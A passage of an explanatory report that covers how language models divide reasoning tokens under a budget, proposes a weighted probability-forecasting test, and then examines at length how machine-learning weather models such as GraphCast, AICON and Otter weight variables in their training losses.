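Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, tried to train this skill in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. Each exam had one easy, one medium and one very hard mathematics problem, which the model had to answer in a fixed order. The model learned from examples to predict whether a solution would take under 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more, and to skip problems it could not solve. Reinforcement learning then rewarded a correct answer only if the predicted length was also right. The method did not divide rewards by their spread, which avoids the distortions described in the previous section.

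Training used a budget of 1,024 tokens. On exams that put harder problems first, the average score rose from 0.49 to 1.12 out of 3 at that budget, and from 0.15 to 0.93 at 512 tokens. Without this training, the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.87 at 1,024 tokens and 0.49 at 512.

Part of this gain comes from better problem solving rather than better rationing. With 4,096 tokens, when the limit should rarely matter, the trained model still scored 1.13 and the original 0.64. Predicting lengths did not help at the training budget of 1,024 tokens, where a version trained only for correct answers scored 1.19. That version scored only 0.68 with 512 tokens, so the predictions seem to help when the budget is tighter than in training.

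Zhao and colleagues also rescored the finished exams with 1, 2 and 3 points for the easy, medium and very hard problems, and the trained model kept its advantage over the original. The model was never given those point values, so the result doesn't show that it can respond to them.

### The strongest models

None of the four studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026. The most capable models tested were probably GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, released in April and May, but Wang and colleagues ran both with extended reasoning switched off. GPT-5.5's smaller budget for six abstract-reasoning problems was 36 tokens. Little can be inferred from those scores about how either model would divide a long stretch of reasoning, and neither model has been tested on the exams with varied points.

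### A test with probabilities

All four studies award points for correct answers rather than for probabilities, which affects the best way to divide effort. An exam question earns nothing if it is skipped or half solved, but a forecaster can report the base rate without working on a question, and partial work can improve the score.

A direct test could ask a model for 20 probabilities that a computer can calculate exactly, such as the chance of winning various card and dice games. The prompt would state each question's weight, the shared token budget, and the formula for the total score, which is the weighted sum of the negative Brier scores. Half the questions, chosen at random, would have a weight of 9 and the rest a weight of 1. A second version would swap the weights and change nothing else.

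Because the true probability p is known, the researchers could compare the average of (q − p)² for the same question at each weight, where q is the model's report. They would not have to work out which tokens belonged to which question. They would also need to ask each question alone at several budgets to learn how quickly more reasoning reduces the error.

If reasoning tokens reduce squared error as the clinic records did, questions with a weight of 9 should have a third of the error of the other questions. A model that ignores the weights would show no difference between the two versions. Other versions could multiply every weight by ten, which should change nothing, or use the log score, which should shift effort towards probabilities near 0 or 1.

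## Weather models that predict many quantities under one loss

A weather model makes far more estimates at once than any of the exams in the previous section require. GraphCast, a neural network introduced in the 2022 paper of the same name, predicts 227 numbers at each of about a million points on the globe. They cover six quantities, including temperature, wind and humidity, at 37 heights, plus five quantities at or near the surface. Each step predicts six hours ahead, and the model uses its own output as input for the next step until the forecast reaches ten days. One network of about 37 million parameters makes all these predictions, and it is trained on one weighted sum of squared errors.

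Weather models are a clear practical case because developers publish their loss weights and can compare every component with the observed weather, in physical units. Most of the models also train on the same data, a reconstruction of past weather called ERA5. As in the earlier training experiments, the loss weights matter because capacity, data and training time are limited.

### The GraphCast loss

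Vilkoviskiy, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *GraphCast-Mamba*, give a compact version of the loss, which amounts to

Σⱼ wⱼ · averageᵢ[ aᵢ · ((forecastᵢⱼ − actualᵢⱼ)/σⱼ)² ],

where i runs over the points of the grid and j over the quantities, counting each height separately.

The scale σⱼ is the standard deviation of the change in quantity j over six hours. Without it, errors in pressure, measured in pascals, would dominate the loss, and errors in humidity, measured in kilograms per kilogram, would barely count. With it, a forecast of no change has an average scaled error of about 1 for every quantity, so if a model starts by predicting no change, the weights wⱼ are each quantity's share of its initial loss.

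The area weight aᵢ corrects for differences in the area of grid cells. Lines of longitude converge towards the poles, so a grid cell at 60° latitude covers half the area of one at the equator and gets half the weight. The area weights average 1.

For the quantities above the surface, wⱼ depends on height. Meteorologists label heights by air pressure, which is about 1,000 hectopascals (hPa) near the ground and 50 hPa at around 20 kilometres. Each of the six quantities has a total weight of 1, divided among its levels in proportion to pressure, a proxy for air density. In the 13-level version that Vilkoviskiy and colleagues use, the 1,000 hPa level gets 16.6% of a quantity's weight and the 50 hPa level gets 0.8%.

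Temperature two metres above the ground has a weight of 1, as much as air temperature at all the other heights combined. Sea-level pressure, precipitation and each of the two components of wind at ten metres have a weight of 0.1. The weights add up to 7.4, so for a forecast of no change, two-metre temperature accounts for 13.5% of the loss and each component of the ten-metre wind for 1.4%.

GraphCast's developers tuned the surface weights until the model's skill on validation data was roughly comparable across variables. The 0.1 weight on wind therefore does not mean that they considered wind a tenth as important as temperature.

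### From a weight to a share of the loss

As a model learns, each quantity's share of the loss moves away from its weight, because some quantities are easier to predict than others. *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares five models using a common loss with GraphCast's weights, but scales each error by the quantity's overall spread across all places and times instead of by its six-hour change. The table applies these weights and scales to GraphCast's errors one day ahead, as measured in *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* (Zhdanov, Lucic and colleagues, 2026), and gives each quantity's share of the total for the four quantities listed.

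| Quantity | Weight | Overall spread | Error after one day | Share of the weight | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-metre temperature | 1 | 20.4 °C | 0.48 °C | 77% | 11% |
| Eastward surface wind | 0.1 | 5.2 m/s | 0.69 m/s | 8% | 36% |
| Northward surface wind | 0.1 | 4.6 m/s | 0.72 m/s | 8% | 50% |
| Sea-level pressure | 0.1 | 13.5 hPa | 0.49 hPa | 8% | 3% |

Temperature contributes 1 × (0.48/20.4)², or about 0.00055, to the loss, and the eastward wind contributes 0.1 × (0.69/5.2)², or about 0.0018. The wind's contribution is more than three times as large even though its weight is a tenth of temperature's.

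Much of the 20.4 °C spread is the difference between the tropics and the poles, which any reasonable model gets right. Dividing by such a large number makes the remaining errors look small. GraphCast's own scaling is based on changes over six hours, a period in which that difference barely varies, so it should give temperature a larger share of the loss.

A model can devote more of its capacity to a component that makes up a large share of the loss. Under the power-law rule from the second section, the return on giving component i one more parameter is proportional to wᵢLᵢ/Nᵢ, where wᵢ is the component's weight, Nᵢ is the number of parameters it already has, and Lᵢ is the part of its loss that extra parameters could remove. The best division would therefore give each component parameters in proportion to wᵢLᵢ. No number of parameters can remove the error in a wind forecast that comes from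 chaos in the atmosphere, so that error doesn't count toward Lᵢ.

### How developers choose the weights

Many developers start from GraphCast's loss weights. Nguyen, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling transformer neural networks for skillful and reliable medium-range weather forecasting*, used its pressure and surface weights for their model, Stormer, without further tuning. They justify the extra weight near the ground by the importance of weather there to society, and *Sonny* (2026) gives the same reason. That reason doesn't explain the low weight on surface wind, which came from tuning a different network.

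The German weather service, Deutscher Wetterdienst, made its AICON model fully operational in March 2026. Göcke, Jacob and colleagues (2026, *AICON*) chose their own loss weights so that every variable and level would contribute about equally to the loss after the first training step.

| Quantity in AICON | Weight |
|---|---|
| Pressure, at the surface and above | 15 |
| Relative humidity at two metres | 5 |
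| Temperature | 1 |
| Specific humidity | 0.5 |
| Wind, at ten metres and above | 0.1 |

A further weight rises from 1 at the top level to 5 at the lowest, a gentler slope than GraphCast's.

The weight of 15 for pressure probably compensates for the scaling rather than reflecting a strong preference. AICON divides most variables by their overall spread, and its levels follow the terrain. Much of the spread in pressure on such a level comes from differences in the height of the ground, which never change. A three-hour change in pressure is tiny compared with that spread, so without a large weight it would barely affect the loss. GraphCast deals with the same problem by scaling errors by typical changes. Comparing a weight of 15 in one model with a weight of 0.1 in another therefore requires knowing the scales too.

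Changing the error measure can also upset the balance among variables. *FastNet* (2025) describes a model with pressure weights like GraphCast's and a loss that compares forecasts with the actual weather separately at each spatial scale. That loss gave too much weight to northward wind and humidity, and too little to temperature and geopotential (a measure of the height of a pressure level). The developers corrected this by dividing each variable's loss by the loss between real weather states six hours apart, so that each variable's error is again measured relative to the error of a forecast of no change.

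Some models adjust the weights during training. *EMFormer* (2026) gives each variable a learned number w that scales its loss by an exponential factor, and adds w as a penalty so that the model can't simply suppress a difficult variable. In the usual form of this method, a variable with loss L contributes

L/eʷ + w,

which is lowest when eʷ = L. The first term then equals 1 for every variable, so the contributions stay equal throughout training, whereas AICON's weights equalise them only at the start. A 10% reduction in any variable's loss is then worth the same. EMFormer phases this in gradually, starting with a loss that weights errors only by area.

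### Scoring a whole distribution

The single forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. Several days ahead, the average of many possible storms is a smooth, blurred field that resembles none of them. Newer models therefore produce an ensemble of forecasts, and several train on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), the sum of Brier scores that Wessel and colleagues used for wind speed. If F(z) is the forecast probability that a quantity will be at most z, and the outcome is y, the score is

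CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz,

where 1[y ≤ z] is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. Lower is better, and for distributions with a finite mean the score is strictly proper.

For an ensemble, a second form is easier to calculate. If X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, the score equals

E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|.

Suppose a forecast gives equal chances to 10 °C and 14 °C, and the temperature turns out to be 13 °C. The average distance from the outcome is 2, and the average distance between two draws from the forecast is also 2. The score is the first average minus half the second, or 2 − 1 = 1. Without the subtracted term, a model would do best by putting every ensemble member at the median. If a forecast gives a single value with certainty, that term is zero and the score is the absolute error.

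Diaconu, Markou and colleagues (2026), in *Otter Weather*, credit two earlier models, FGN and AIFS-CRPS, with pioneering this kind of training. Their own model, Otter, trains first on an error weighted by latitude and pressure, then on the CRPS. Zhdanov and colleagues train their model, MOSAIC, on a version of the CRPS that corrects for the small size of the ensemble, with weights in the style of GraphCast's. The model in *Enhancing a high resolution data-driven weather prediction model with surface descriptors* (2026), which adds local detail from descriptions of the terrain, also uses the CRPS. It takes its weights from the model it builds on, which are 1.0 for temperature and 0.1 for each component of wind.

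Moving weights from squared error to the CRPS changes what they do, because the CRPS is measured in the units of the quantity itself. Doubling every error and spread doubles the CRPS but quadruples the squared error. Suppose the CRPS for each quantity in the earlier table is proportional to its error divided by its spread. With the same weights, temperature's share of the loss rises from 11% to 42%, and the combined share of the two wind components falls from 86% to 52%. A developer who copies GraphCast's weights into a CRPS loss may therefore be favouring temperature much more than before. (Extra weight on strong winds, discussed in an earlier section, changes the balance within a single component in a similar way.)

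### What happens when only the loss changes

The most direct evidence on weights comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who trained Stormer with and without the pressure weighting. The weighted version made better forecasts, but they don't discuss how the effect differed between variables or heights. The result therefore doesn't show whether, or by how much, the weighting made forecasts of the upper atmosphere less accurate.

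Their standard evaluation would probably not reveal such a loss, because its nine quantities are all at the surface or at pressure levels of 500 hPa or more. It includes none of the seven levels from 50 to 400 hPa, which get 24% of the upper-air weight under pressure weighting, compared with 54% if all 13 levels counted equally.

Poor predictions of one quantity can also make later predictions of others worse, because errors high in the atmosphere feed into the next step and can eventually reach the surface. Training on several steps at once gives lightly weighted quantities some indirect weight, since they affect later errors in heavily weighted ones. Nguyen and colleagues used multi-step training for their final model but not when comparing weights.

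GraphCast's results suggest that low weights may reduce accuracy. It tends to do worse than HRES, a leading physics-based forecast, at pressures of 50 hPa or less. Nine of its 37 levels are in that range, but together they get only 0.66% of the total weight. However, HRES differs from GraphCast in almost every respect, so the comparison can't show how much a higher weight would help.

A high weight didn't guarantee good forecasts in AICON. Göcke and colleagues compared it with ICON, the service's physics-based model, which has the same resolution and starts from the same estimate of the current weather. Surface pressure had a weight of 15 but was a weak point for AICON beyond about two days. The researchers had also tested a coarser version trained on eight steps at a time. In June 2025, that version beat ICON on most upper-air variables in the northern hemisphere and the tropics but did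 worse near the surface at short range. The operational version did better than ICON near the surface in the first few days and had mixed results higher up. The paper lists only one set of weights, so the reversal probably comes from differences in resolution, training and test period.

Two other controlled comparisons change the shape of the loss without changing the weights. The model in *Learning to Advect* (2026) uses a reversed Huber loss, which is linear for small errors and quadratic for large ones. This loss did at least as well as squared error on every variable tested. The gains in geopotential, temperature and wind grew over the ten days, while the results for humidity hardly changed.

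Zhdanov and colleagues compared the CRPS with squared error in a smaller training run. They measured the error of the ensemble average six hours ahead, relative to each quantity's normal variability, and averaged it equally over 82 outputs. The error was 0.1705 with the CRPS and 0.1721 with squared error, a difference of about 1%. Replacing the optimiser, the procedure that updates the parameters, raised the error by 5%, and starting from a coarser internal grid raised it by 4%.

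Differences of that size make it hard to learn about loss weights by comparing finished systems. Among the five models that Yu and colleagues tested, Aurora had the lowest weighted loss when trained on the most data and was best at surface wind, while GraphCast was best at two-metre temperature. All five had the same data and test, but their architectures and default training losses differed. Aurora, for example, normally trains on absolute errors and GraphCast on squared errors. Yu and colleagues conclude that the weighted loss is "only a rough indicator" of a model's performance. They varied network size but not the loss weights, so their results don't give the effective parameter shares that the translation experiments measured.

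A better architecture can also improve every variable at once. Vilkoviskiy and colleagues left GraphCast's loss weights and network unchanged, but added a second network that retains information from earlier steps and corrects each forecast. For forecasts ten days ahead, the weighted loss fell by 22%, and typical errors fell by between 7% and 15% in all 11 groups of variables.

The computing time required helps explain why developers rarely test the weights. Yu and colleagues' experiments took more than 430,000 GPU hours, and GraphCast's training took four weeks on 32 specialised processors. Even in studies that needed less computing, researchers have tested other things. Zhdanov and colleagues, for example, ran eight sets of controlled comparisons, none of which varied the weights. But the basic version of Otter trains in less than 3.5 days on a single A100 GPU, so a developer could use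 one to train ten copies with different weights in about five weeks and report the gains and losses in accuracy for every variable at every height.
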